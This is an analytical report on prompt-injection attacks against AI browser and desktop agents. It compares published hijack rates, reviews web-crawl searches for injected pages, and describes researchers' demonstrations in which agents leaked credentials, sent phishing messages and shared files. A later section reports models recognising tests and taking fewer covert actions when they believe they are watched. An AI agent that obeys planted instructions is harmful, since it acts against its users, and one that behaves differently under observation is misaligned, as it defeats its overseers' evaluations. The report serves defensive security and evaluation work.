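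The figures here for Google's models come from sources outside Google. *SIR* reports 28% for Gemini 3.5 Flash against an adaptive attacker. The Decoder reports attack rates of up to 92% for a group of models, including Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1, on Gray Swan's first benchmark. These tests used different attacks and budgets, so the figures don't show whether Google's models improved.

Publishing more can make a company look worse. Anthropic's 78.6% is alarming, while a competitor that publishes no rate has no comparable figure to explain. But the lack of a published rate is not evidence of safety, and the GPT-5.6 models did much worse than Opus 5 on the one recent benchmark that tested both.

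### Zero in 129 scenarios

In the July browser test, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 with auto mode on. Auto mode, Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards, combines detectors that scan incoming content with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, so an attack has to get past both. The Decoder suggested in its headline that Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection, but noted that no attacks succeeded only when auto mode was on.

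A test can produce no hijacks even if the true rate isn't zero. If attackers could break a share $p$ of all scenarios, the chance of seeing no hijack in 129 randomly chosen ones would be $(1-p)^{129}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/129} \approx 2.3\%.$$

The result is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 2.3% of scenarios. Counting all 1,290 tries, ten per scenario, would lower the limit to about 0.23% of tries, but only if the tries were independent. The clustering in Anthropic's other results shows that they aren't, so ten failed tries in one scenario are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

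Even the 2.3% holds only for a random sample of the situations that matter, and the 129 scenarios aren't one. Anthropic curated them and selected environments in which the model always sees the attack. This makes the test harder for the agent than ordinary browsing, where most pages contain no injection. The test could also be easier than real attacks, because red-teamers may have missed the types of page where the agent is weakest. Attackers look for a scenario that works and then reuse it, so a weakness in 1% of scenarios could account for most of the hijacks.

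How safe such a result sounds to users depends on whether it is counted by try or by scenario. Anthropic tells users of Claude in Chrome, on a help page, that the attack success rate for Opus 4.8 is below 0.08% against known effective techniques. This seems to be the July result for Opus 4.8 with auto mode, which was one successful try in 1,290. Counted by scenario, the same success is 1 in 129, or about 0.8%. The qualification "known effective" matters because it excludes new techniques, which had raised Opus 4.5's measured rate from 1.4% to 16.7%.

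It is also unclear how adaptive the July browser test was. Anthropic calls it an adaptive evaluation and gives the attacker 10 tries per scenario, but it also describes environments that already contain attacks from professional red-teamers. If the red-teamers wrote those attacks before auto mode reached its current form, they had no chance to look for ways past it. Anthropic had previously reported results from a live bug bounty, in which outsiders attacked its latest model directly and could change their approach. The bounty for Opus 5 was still being set up when the system card came out.

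## Injections found on the open web and in released products

Red teams write injections to learn how an agent will behave. Only evidence from outside the laboratory can show how many injections other people write, where they put them, and whether any of them work. Reports often mix up three kinds of evidence that measure different things.

| Evidence | What it can count | What it can't count |
|---|---|---|
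| Injections on live pages | Pages with text aimed at AI systems, sorted by apparent purpose | Agents that read the text or obeyed it |
| Researchers' demonstrations on released products | Products in which an attack worked at least once | How often it works, or whether criminals have used it |
| Confirmed harm to users | People who lost money, data or control of an account | Losses that nobody noticed or traced to an agent |

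### Google's search of a web archive

In April 2026 Google published results from searching Common Crawl, a public archive of monthly snapshots that each cover 2 to 3 billion web pages. Most are static pages, including blogs, forums and comment sections, and Google describes them as coming from the English-speaking web. The archive lacks most social media because its crawler skips sites that require a login or disallow crawling.

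Google first searched the pages for well-known injection phrases. It then used its Gemini model to classify the intent of each suspicious passage and check whether the passage fitted the rest of the page, and people reviewed the results. Searching for phrases alone would have produced mostly false positives, because most of the pages that contained them were research papers, blog posts and articles about prompt injection.

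Much of what remained was harmless or self-serving. Some site owners played pranks, such as telling AI assistants to change their tone. Others wanted AI summaries to include extra context, promoted their business over its rivals, or tried to keep AI systems away. One page sent AI readers to a second page that never finished loading.

Google found only a few injections aimed at stealing data, and the example it shows is a site owner's experiment. Other pages told the agent to delete all the files on the user's machine. Google considers the deletion example unlikely to work and attributes most such pages to individuals running experiments or pranks. It saw few signs of the more advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025.

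Google reports a 32% increase in the malicious category between November 2025 and February 2026 but gives no absolute counts, so the rise could be from 25 pages to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. Google also doesn't say whether it adjusted for the size of the snapshots. If one snapshot had 2 billion pages and a later one had 3 billion, the number of malicious pages would rise by 50% even if their share of all pages stayed the same.

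The increase may still be real. Google expects more attacks because agents have become more capable, and so more valuable as targets, and because attackers can now automate their work. Those are good reasons to expect growth, but the 32% figure is weak evidence of its rate.

### Two searches by security companies

*Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026), by Unit 42 of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes 12 cases from the company's detection records. One page contained an instruction for AI models to print the same word five million times. Others were meant to make an agent donate money, buy running shoes or send $5,000 to the attacker.

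The most elaborate case was a scam advert for military glasses. The page contained 24 injections aimed at AI systems that check adverts, in the hope that at least one would get the advert approved. Unit 42 believes this was the first reported attack of its kind, but knows of no confirmed case of such an attack working on a deployed ad-checking system.

The most common aim in Unit 42's records was to make the AI produce irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%) and getting content past AI moderators (9.5%). Unit 42 gives no totals, but its other percentages imply a minimum number of URLs. Addresses ending in ".dev" made up 4.3% of the URLs with injections, and those ending in ".org" made up 4.0%. Since the percentages differ, the two groups differ by at least one URL, and allowing for rounding, that difference is at most 0.4% of the total. The records therefore cover at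 least 250 URLs, though many could belong to the same site.

Unit 42 rates severity by what the attacker wanted, because it has little information about which techniques succeed. A hidden comment telling an AI to delete its database is rated "critical" even if no agent that visits the page has a database to delete. A count of critical injections therefore measures attackers' intentions, and some of those injections are probably jokes.

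Visible text accounted for 37.8% of the recorded injections. Another 19.8% were in attributes of the page code, and 16.9% used styling that stops text from displaying. The last two kinds don't normally appear in a screenshot, so more than a third of the injections would probably never have reached an agent that relies on screenshots alone.

Forcepoint, another security company, published its findings in the same week as Google. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* analysed ten live pages that the company's systems had flagged for containing one of four stock phrases. Two of the pages carried instructions to make payments, one to reveal a secret key, and one to delete what looked like a backup folder.

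Sewani concludes that attackers are using injections as weapons and that in every case "a real-world action executes". The ten analyses don't support the second claim, because they only describe pages and never show an agent following the instructions.

The purpose of these injections is also less clear than Sewani suggests. The page that contained a request for a key also instructed AI systems not to reveal "the flag", which in security contests is a hidden string that players try to find. That instruction may only have been meant to stop contestants from using AI. Two other pages contained requests for a poem about corn and for repeated mentions of cows. Sewani takes the appearance of the same injection on several sites as a sign of organised tools, but people copying a joke from one another would produce the same result.

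Both companies list the page asking for $5,000, so adding up their cases would count it twice. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. The two look-alike sites that Zscaler described in July show more planning, since a network of code repositories supported at least one of them.

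### What these searches would miss

Google and Forcepoint both started their searches with familiar injection phrases, so they could find only injections that contained them. Agents more readily follow instructions that resemble the user's task, so an attacker would do better to disguise a harmful command as another step in an installation guide, which needs none of those phrases. The searches therefore probably found mostly crude attacks and missed many of the most effective ones.

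They would also miss attacks in several other places:

- E-mails, private messages and shared documents don't appear in a crawl of public pages.
- Google left social media for a separate study, although people have already observed injections there.
- A search of page text can't find words drawn inside an image.
- Unit 42 found injections that a script assembles after the page loads. An archive of the original page code may not contain them in readable form.
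- An attacker who controls a server can send a clean page to a known crawler and the injection to agents.

All these gaps lead searches to undercount injections. The number of injected pages is also a poor measure of how many agents encounter one, because a search counts a page once whether it has a million visitors or none. Many of the injections target systems that summarise pages, rank them or collect their text, and whoever planted them would gain nothing from an agent that someone has asked to book a hotel.

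### Demonstrations on released products

Brave's researchers disclosed an attack on Perplexity's Comet browser in August 2025. Comet could carry out malicious instructions after a user pointed it at a public Reddit post, according to Futurism. The researchers then published further attacks, including the faint text in screenshots, to show that the problem extended beyond one careless company. According to *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, a short account by one of the researchers, OpenAI adopted several of their security recommendations when it released Atlas.

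In June 2026, the security company LayerX demonstrated an attack on six browsers and extensions: Atlas, Comet, Anthropic's Claude extension, Fellou, Genspark and Sigma. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that all six copied a user's login credentials and sent them to the attacker, and that none flagged this as a breach of its rules. The demonstration used a harmless stand-in file.

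Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, made the broadest claims. In March, it announced that attackers could make Comet hand over local files and credentials (Zenity, 2026). In August, its researchers presented more than 20 issues in products from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity at the Black Hat conference. The table combines accounts from SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking*, Gulf News' *Browser AI flaws let hidden prompts blast spam to all your WhatsApp* and CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers*.

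| Product | What the researchers achieved |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas | Sent phishing messages to all of a user's WhatsApp contacts, and got an Amazon order placed for delivery to the attacker |
| Claude in Chrome | Copied a user's e-mail, shared the user's Google Drive files with the attacker, and took over other accounts, including Slack |
| Comet | Read local files, stole credentials and compromised a password manager account |
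| Comet, Gemini in Chrome and Copilot in Edge | Reached developer tools and internal services, which could give an attacker control of the computer |

The articles call these "zero-click" attacks because the victim doesn't have to click anything malicious, but the user still has to give the agent a task that leads it to the injection. For the WhatsApp attack, the user asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter through a post on X. Other attacks began with an e-mail or a calendar invitation. Google searched none of these three places, so the mostly crude injections it found on static pages don't show that attackers are ignoring the routes Zenity used.

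A demonstration proves only that a product could fail in a certain way on the day of the test. LayerX's six out of six doesn't establish a hijack rate of 100%, because LayerX chose an attack that worked and Mascellino doesn't report how many times the researchers ran it. Zenity's total of more than 20 issues also depends on whether a weakness shared by five products counts as one issue or five.

The number of published attacks on a product is also a poor measure of how vulnerable it is. According to Gulf News, Zenity's researchers found that Atlas had the strongest protections of the products they tested. Yet they concentrated on Atlas, and LayerX also attacked it, as did Roesner and Kohlbrenner. Researchers probably choose well-known products because people care more about the results.

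Zenity reported its Claude findings in December 2025 and January 2026, before Claude Opus 5 existed. They therefore don't contradict Anthropic's July figures, in which no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in the browser with all safeguards on. Anthropic's test may not have included anything similar, so someone would have to repeat Zenity's attacks on the current product to find out whether they still work.

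### How the companies responded

According to LayerX, OpenAI fixed the problem in Atlas, Anthropic attempted a fix that didn't work, Perplexity closed the report without acting, and the makers of Fellou, Genspark and Sigma never replied. LayerX's account appears in Mascellino's article, which doesn't include the companies' own accounts.

TechIntelPro reports that Perplexity responded to Zenity and addressed the browser's part of the problem before Zenity's announcement in March. The attack could also reach 1Password, but 1Password traced the cause to Perplexity's product rather than its own.

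SecurityWeek wrote in August that the attacks on Atlas and Claude in Chrome remained unpatched. Anthropic had classified the reports as "informative", while OpenAI had acknowledged a report it received in January. OpenAI said it had strengthened Atlas's protections earlier in the year and extended them to browsing in its newer ChatGPT app. The attacks could remain unpatched despite those changes, because a developer can train an agent to refuse more attacks without removing the ability that makes them possible. Neither SecurityWeek nor Gulf News reports that anyone repeated the attacks after OpenAI's updates. OpenAI was due to shut Atlas down on 9 August, a few days after the presentation.

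Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a flaw. Agents are useful because they can read content on one site and act on another, and several of Zenity's attacks exploit this ability. CTech reports that some companies issued fixes while others argued the behaviour was intended. Michael Bargury, Zenity's co-founder, told CTech that "this is not a bug we can patch away". A fix for one demonstrated attack therefore gives users little assurance against the next.

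Researchers who report a weakness in a browser's design without a complete attack may find it harder to get a response, as Roesner and Kohlbrenner did with OpenAI. According to the University of Washington, Perplexity also declined their report, and Anthropic and Firefox did not respond, but Roesner described good exchanges with Google, Microsoft and Brave. Trail of Bits did not name the products in its demonstrations after the vendors declined to coordinate with it, so readers can't tell whether those attacks overlap with ones other researchers have reported.

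### Victims and production data

Neither Zscaler's report nor any of these searches or demonstrations documents a user losing money or data to a hijacked agent outside a test. Unit 42 describes most earlier real-world cases as low-impact, such as hidden lines in CVs and academic papers meant to get a favorable review from an AI.

Incident databases can present demonstrations as actual harm. OECD's *Critical Security Flaws in AI-Powered Browsers Enable Zero-Click Attacks and Data Breaches* (2026) classifies the WhatsApp messages as harm users had already suffered, although Zenity's researchers had produced them to demonstrate the attack. The summary is AI-generated, and the OECD warns readers not to treat entries as its official view. Anyone using such a database to count victims has to check each entry against the original report.

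Zenity also reports finding an active campaign to steal credentials through agents' skill files. This is stronger evidence of criminal activity than a prank on a personal website, but the campaign has not necessarily succeeded. Skill files also reach an agent differently from web pages it happens to visit.

These reports may not mention victims because there have been few. Gulf News describes adoption of AI browsers as modest, partly because the agents are slow. Google says AI systems used to be unreliable at carrying out an attacker's instructions, even after a successful injection. Criminals who can already deceive people may have had little reason to target agents.

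There may also be victims who don't know their agent was hijacked. An agent acts through the user's logins, so a bank or e-mail service may record the hijacked agent's actions as the user's own. The agent may also still finish the user's task, as it did in one of the *AgentHijack* runs. A user who later finds an unfamiliar payment would probably report it as ordinary card fraud.

Developers are in the best position to find out which explanation is right, because some of their safeguards already look for injections while people use the product. Anthropic, for example, tracks false alarms in actual use, but when it compared two versions of its browser safeguards, it gave only a ratio, without the number of alarms or the number of attacks caught.

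The total number of alarms wouldn't be enough either. Malicious injections are probably rare among the pages that agents read, so false alarms could easily outnumber real attacks, as they do when a judge scores a test with few hijacks. For the figures to be informative, a developer would have to publish how many pages or sessions were checked, how many alarms people confirmed as attacks, and in how many of those attacks the agent had already begun to act.

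## From a test result to a real-world hijack rate

Red teams measure how often an agent obeys an injection that it has already met. Users need to know how often a hijack happens across everything they ask the agent to do, including the many tasks with no injection in them. That rate, in hijacks per task, is the product of five chances:

$$p_{\text{meet}} \times p_{\text{read}} \times p_{\text{act}} \times p_{\text{finish}} \times p_{\text{free}}$$

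Here $p_{\text{meet}}$ is the chance that a task leads the agent to a page, message or file with a malicious injection, and $p_{\text{read}}$ is the chance that the injection then enters the model's input. The chance that the agent starts on the attacker's goal is $p_{\text{act}}$, the chance that it completes all the steps is $p_{\text{finish}}$, and the chance that no safeguard or person stops the agent is $p_{\text{free}}$. Each chance is conditional on all the earlier events, so multiplying an attempt rate from one test by a completion rate from another can give a badly wrong answer.

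| Factor | What a red team usually does with it |
|---|---|
| $p_{\text{meet}}$ | Sets it to 1 by putting the injection on a page the task requires |
| $p_{\text{read}}$ | Often sets it to 1 by choosing cases in which the model always sees the attack |
| $p_{\text{act}}$ | Measures it as the attempt rate |
| $p_{\text{finish}}$ | Measures it together with $p_{\text{act}}$ as the attack success rate |
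| $p_{\text{free}}$ | Measures it for safeguards that are switched on, but has to assume how the user would react |

Suppose that 1 task in 10,000 exposes the agent to an injection and that 2% of these exposures end in a hijack. Both numbers are invented, and the 2% is the product of the last four factors. The rate is then 2 hijacks per million tasks. Someone who runs ten tasks a day has about a 0.7% chance of at least one hijack in a year, and may find that acceptable. But if the company that makes the agent has users who run 10 million tasks a day in total, 1,000 of those tasks involve an injection and 20 end in a hijack.

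The next table, also invented, shows the number of hijacks per day in 10 million tasks under other assumptions.

| Exposure | 0.1% of exposures succeed | 2% succeed | 20% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 task in 1,000 | 10 | 200 | 2,000 |
| 1 task in 10,000 | 1 | 20 | 200 |
| 1 task in 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 2 |

Red-teaming can help someone choose a column but not a row. Even the choice of column is uncertain, because it assumes that the tasks, attacks, agent and agent's behaviour in the test match those in real use.

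### Whose tasks and whose attacks

In every RedTeamCUA task, the user asks the agent to carry out instructions that someone else has written, and this strongly affects the results. When the user approved every request, attacks on Operator succeeded in 41.4% of cases with a general request and 21.1% with a specific one, but in only 1.4% when the user just wanted the agent to find the instructions and report them. The drop was much smaller for GPT-4o, from 66.8% with a general request to 65.5% with a specific one and 37.0% when the agent only had to find and report the instructions. A single discount therefore can't correct every agent's results for unrepresentative tasks.

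A developer can do better by measuring a rate for each kind of task and weighting it by that kind's share of the tasks in which the agent meets an injection, which may differ from its share of all tasks. Cao and colleagues' comparison of replying to e-mails with summarising them shows how much the weights can matter. Suppose 10% of tasks involve e-mail, where 11% of injections succeed, and 1% succeed in the other 90% of tasks. The average is 2%, as in the example above. If injections are spread evenly over the tasks, 1,000 exposures lead to 20 hijacks, but if attackers send all their injections by e-mail, they lead to 110.

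The content around an injection could also affect the hijack rate. Liao and colleagues used one injection point on each site and added no other chat messages as distraction, which they list as a limitation. In a busy inbox, an agent might overlook the injection, or it might notice that the message looks different from the genuine ones.

Real attackers may also write better or worse injections than the testers did. In RedTeamCUA, injections written as code worked better in the file store and those in ordinary language worked better in the chat service, perhaps because each looked more natural in that setting. An attacker who knew this would choose the better version for each site, whereas the benchmark averages the two. OpenAI's published test of GPT-5.5 was narrower. According to VentureBeat, it covered only known attacks that arrived through connectors, which link the model to outside services.

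Known attacks approximate fairly well what a lazy attacker would try. Most injections researchers have found on the open web are crude, so a fixed set of strong attacks is probably harder for an agent to resist than the average injection it would meet today. But a few good injections could cause most of the hijacks, and testing with known attacks reveals least about those.

### The tested agent and the one people use

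Anthropic's July browser test ran the models in Claude Cowork, another of its products that can use a browser. Anthropic reported one rate with no safeguards and one with auto mode. But it says Cowork always scans incoming content for injections, even when auto mode is off, and the test did not include scanning without auto mode. For someone who uses Opus 4.8 with auto mode off, the published figures suggest only that the rate is somewhere between 0.08% and 31.5%.

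Small changes to the harness can also change the result. When Liao and colleagues gave agents the accessibility tree as well as screenshots, the attack success rate fell from 31.2% to 16.4% for the computer-use version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 66.2% to 54.2% for GPT-4o. It rose slightly for Operator, from 7.6% to 8.5%. Every agent they compared completed fewer user tasks with the tree, so a developer might well leave it out of the product.

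Safeguards change between releases too. VentureBeat gives Opus 4.8's browser rate with safeguards as 0.5% in May 2026, while Anthropic published a rate of 0.08% in July. A developer can test exactly what it ships and repeat the test after every update. Outsiders often can't tell which safeguards are running, so their results may describe an outdated version.

### Agents that recognise a test

A hijack rate is also misleading if the agent behaves differently because it has noticed the test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models records of conversations and agent runs, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them which kind each one was. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing would score 0.5. The newest models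 from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones.

Asking a model whether it is being tested may make it suspicious, so Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted. Their records of agents in real use came mostly from coding sessions, so the scores could differ for shopping or e-mail. They measured only whether models can recognise a test, not whether models act on that recognition.

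Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments in which models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned that they were in a test, and more when researchers removed that reasoning. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models that said they were being tested behaved much the same as before. *Instrumental Choices* (2026), a benchmark of unwanted behaviour in agents, reports a search of 1,680 runs for such remarks, in which the clear cases usually accompanied a refusal or a safe result. That doesn't prove that recognising the test caused the good behaviour, because an agent that is already suspicious of a request may be more likely both to mention a test and to refuse.

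The error could also go in the other direction. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave badly because it believes nothing in a simulation has consequences. An agent that thinks the bank document is fake has less reason to protect it.

Whether a refusal in an injection test would also happen in real use depends on what made the agent suspicious. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes suspicion that comes from the task from suspicion that comes from the environment. If a notice on a shopping page asks for a bank document, the agent may conclude that someone is testing it and refuse. It would probably refuse the same notice on a real site for the same reason. But if a numeric web address or an almost empty home folder made the agent suspicious, it might not refuse on a user's computer, where those clues would be missing.

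Telling an agent that it is dealing with a real user doesn't stop it from suspecting a test. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models that had been told this still estimated a 15% to 55% chance that they were being tested. Contexts written in the style of AI researchers raised the estimates by a further 13% to 27%. Testers would therefore do better to start with pages and messages that ordinary people wrote and add the injection to those.

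Developers can also check how realistic a test looks to the model. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the Beam model mentions being tested during safety evaluations with how often it does so in real traffic. The rates were similar except in an evaluation of jailbreaks, which are attempts by the user to talk a model out of its rules. This check finds only suspicions the model states. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 stated such suspicions less often than Anthropic's other recent models, but an analysis of its internal workings found cases where it was aware of a grader without saying so.

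These studies mostly concern chats, coding and tests of a model's honesty or goals, so they can't show how much a model's hijack rate changes when it recognizes that it's being tested. A red team could measure that by running the same injections on two versions of the computer, one with obvious signs of a test and one with as few as possible. If the hijack rates matched, recognizing those signs would probably matter little. The more realistic version would be the better guide to real use if the rates differed, though it might still contain some signs of a test.

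### Exposure

Published counts of injections in the field cover web pages, not tasks, so they don't give $p_{\text{meet}}$. Exposure may also be changing. Help Net Security quotes a Google figure of a 32% rise in three months. That figure is too uncertain for a forecast, but if exposure grew at that rate for a year, it would triple, and the 20 daily hijacks in the example would become about 60 even if the agent stayed the same.

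Exposure also depends on the other factors. Attackers have more reason to write injections for an agent that obeys them, has many users and can make payments. If a new safeguard halved the hijack chance, some attackers might give up, and hijacks would then fall by more than half. A new function that let the agent send money could raise exposure even if the agent were no easier to fool. A hijack rate calculated with last year's exposure can therefore be wrong, because the change being evaluated may also have changed exposure.

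A developer can still work with a range. If they believe exposure lies between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000, they can calculate the hijack rate at each end and see whether they would make the same release decision. If so, they don't need a better estimate yet.

### Too high or too low

The claim that tests overstate the danger is partly a matter of definition, because the hijack rate is always higher when every task contains an attack than when harmless tasks are counted too. But tests also seem to exaggerate the chance of a hijack once the agent encounters an attack. RedTeamCUA assumes that the attacker has guessed the user's task correctly, and it gives the agent the computer's administrator password. Anthropic lets its attacker practise on the exact scenario. Researchers may then select the attacks that worked, as with the 50 RedTeamCUA cases whose selection raised Operator's rate from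 7.6% to 46%. An ordinary injection aimed at an ordinary user would probably succeed much less often.

A test may understate the real-world hijack rate because it averages over all its scenarios, including those where nothing works. An attacker can practise on a private copy of the agent and publish only an injection that succeeded. Anthropic notes that a single injection on a public page can compromise any agent that processes it, without the attacker having to target specific users. Attacks on an unprotected Opus 5 worked in only one desktop scenario, where about 7.5% of tries succeeded. For an attacker who had found that scenario, the relevant rate would be 7.5% rather than the 0.54% average. The attacks in a test may also be too weak. Anthropic says that human researchers consistently do better than automated systems at finding creative attacks, and attackers can keep looking after the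 test ends.

Both arguments can be right, because one is about typical injections and the other is about the best ones. Suppose that in the example with 1,000 daily exposures, a typical injection succeeds 0.1% of the time and the best one 20% of the time. If 1% of exposures involve the best injection, there are about 3 hijacks a day, well below the 20 that a test result of 2% would predict. If attackers copy the best injection until it accounts for half of all exposures, the same agent is hijacked about 100 times a day, five times the prediction.

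At present, test results seem more likely to overstate than understate the real-world hijack rate for the average injection on a web page, because so many of the injections researchers have found are pranks or crude commands. Those searches didn't cover e-mail, so they offer little reassurance about agents that read it. Even for web pages, this could change as soon as one effective attack became easy to copy.

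### Opus 4.5 at 1.4% and 83%

In Anthropic's browser test of November 2025, 1.4% of attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5. In RedTeamCUA's test, which ran from the beginning of the task, the figure was 83%. Both figures could be correct, because the tests differed in at least five ways.

| Difference | Anthropic's browser test | RedTeamCUA | Evidence that it affects the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
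| Case selection | Not described | The 50 cases that worked best on older agents | Documented for those agents |
| Safeguards | Improved browser safeguards on | Not specified for this model | Documented in the browser |
| Interface | Browser extension | Whole desktop, including a terminal | Conjecture for this model |
| Unit | Attacks encountered, with up to 100 tries per environment | Cases, apparently with one run each | Documented difference of unknown size |
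| Attack design | Program combining known techniques | Harmful step presented as part of the user's task | Partly documented in a later browser test |

Safeguards explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it. The rate in the browser was 8.0% without safeguards and 7.6% with the older ones. Even if RedTeamCUA had none of the new safeguards, the remaining difference would be about tenfold.

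Three older agents had higher attack success rates on the 50 selected cases than on the whole benchmark. When they started on the page with the injection, the rates were 2.3 times as high for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 3.0 times for Operator with all requests approved, and 6.1 times for ordinary Operator. If selection inflated Opus 4.5's result by similar amounts, its rate on the whole benchmark would be between about 14% and 36%. This rough estimate may be too low, because Liao and colleagues chose the cases before they tested Opus 4.5, so attacks that happened to succeed against it couldn't have influenced the choice.

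Anthropic's result also depends heavily on the attacks. Opus 4.5's browser rate rose from 1.4% to 16.7% under the professional red-teamers' newer attacks, with the same safeguards, though the attacks may not account for all of the increase. Allowing for case selection in the other test lowers its rate from 83% to somewhere between 14% and 36%, a range that includes 16.7%. The overlap may be partly a coincidence, but it suggests that attack design and case selection could explain most of the gap between the original results.

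The interface's effect is harder to isolate. In Anthropic's own desktop test, 28.0% of single attempts succeeded, so this model's high hijack rates on a desktop are not limited to a university benchmark. But that test used a stronger attacker than the November browser test, so comparing the two can't show that the desktop itself made the agent easier to hijack. A terminal makes some goals easier to carry out, which could plausibly raise the completion rate, but neither test isolates this effect.

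Counting individual tries makes the 1.4% look more precise than it is. Each rate in Anthropic's chart is based on about 2,200 to 3,200 tries, so 1.4% means between about 31 and 45 successful attacks on Opus 4.5. If the attacker used all 100 tries in every environment, there were between 22 and 32 environments. The successes could all have been in one environment, or every environment could have had at least one, so the share of environments with a successful attack could be anywhere from about 3% to 100%. RedTeamCUA's 83% is also uncertain because of the four missing cases.

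Measuring how much each cause contributed would require changing one thing at a time. Running Opus 4.5 on all 864 RedTeamCUA cases would measure the effect of selection, and repeating the run with and without content scanning would measure the effect of the safeguards. Testing the same injection on a browser agent and a desktop agent, with an attack goal that both can achieve, would measure the effect of the interface. Until then, the higher figure matters more for a user who gives the agent a terminal and sends it to follow instructions on a forum. For someone who uses only the browser extension, the 16.7% is a better warning than the 1.4%.

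### Uses that don't depend on exposure

A test result can be useful without an estimate of how often agents meet injections, because a single confirmed hijack proves that one can happen. GPT-4o carried out the attacker's goal in 37% of the cases in which the user had asked only for information. Even one such case would have shown that a request involving no changes to the computer doesn't necessarily protect the user.

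A test can also compare two agents. If $h_A$ and $h_B$ are their hijack chances on exposure and both meet injections equally often, the ratio of their real-world rates is

$$\frac{p_{\text{meet}}\,h_A}{p_{\text{meet}}\,h_B} = \frac{h_A}{h_B}.$$

When two agents are compared by the ratio of their hijack rates, their unknown exposure to attacks cancels out. This works only if both agents took the same test and the ratio is similar for the attacks they would meet in use. It also fails if attackers write mainly for the more popular agent. Comparing figures from different companies' own tests is much riskier. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI reports a robustness score, for which higher is better, while Anthropic reports the share of attacks that succeed. Subtracting either figure from 100% puts the two on the same scale but doesn't make the attacks the same.

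The same cancellation lets a developer measure a safeguard by running the same cases with and without it. The baseline needs care if the cases were selected because attacks had succeeded on them. Liao and colleagues added a warning about injections to the agents' standing instructions and reran the 50 selected cases. The attack success rate fell by nearly half, to around 50%, for both Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Operator with all requests approved. Cao and colleagues had found no significant overall effect from a similar warning. The warning may work better on RedTeamCUA's attacks, but part of the drop could come from the way the cases were selected. Rerunning them without the warning would show how much.

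Repeating an old test is also a good way to notice that a new model is worse, since training on similar attacks can explain an improvement but not a decline. According to VentureBeat, 5.9% of attacks succeeded against Claude Mythos Preview in Anthropic's browser test without safeguards. In the July results, the rate for Claude Mythos 5 was 29.7%. The rate for Opus 4.8 was 31.5% both times, which suggests that the test was the same and that the newer Mythos model was easier to hijack. With auto mode on, no attack succeeded against Mythos 5, so a company that tested only the protected product would have missed the decline.

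### Rate and severity

An average rate gives every hijack the same weight. Suppose one agent is hijacked 20 times a day, costing the user £5 each time, and another is hijacked twice a day, costing the user £5,000 each time. The first has ten times the hijack rate, but its users lose £100 a day, compared with £10,000 for the second. A developer who tried only to lower the average might concentrate on the frequent attacks that cost users little and neglect the ones that cost them most.

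The categories in a benchmark don't necessarily measure severity. Liao and colleagues classify each goal by its immediate effect, so deleting a folder of security settings counts as tampering with data, although they note that the deletion could later make the computer unavailable or help an attacker take it over. A severity rating would have to account for these later effects and whether the user could undo them. The rating should stay separate from the hijack rate, because multiplying the two gives an expected loss that can be the same for many small thefts as for a single ruinous theft.

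An average rate also doesn't show how hijacks are spread over time. An average of 20 a day could mean 20 every day, or none for almost a year and then 7,300 in an afternoon, when an injection on a popular page reaches every vulnerable agent that reads it. A bank can investigate 20 strange payments a day far more easily than 7,300 at once. To prepare for such a day, a developer needs to know, besides the average rate, the most damaging goal that any attack has achieved and how many agents one injection could reach.
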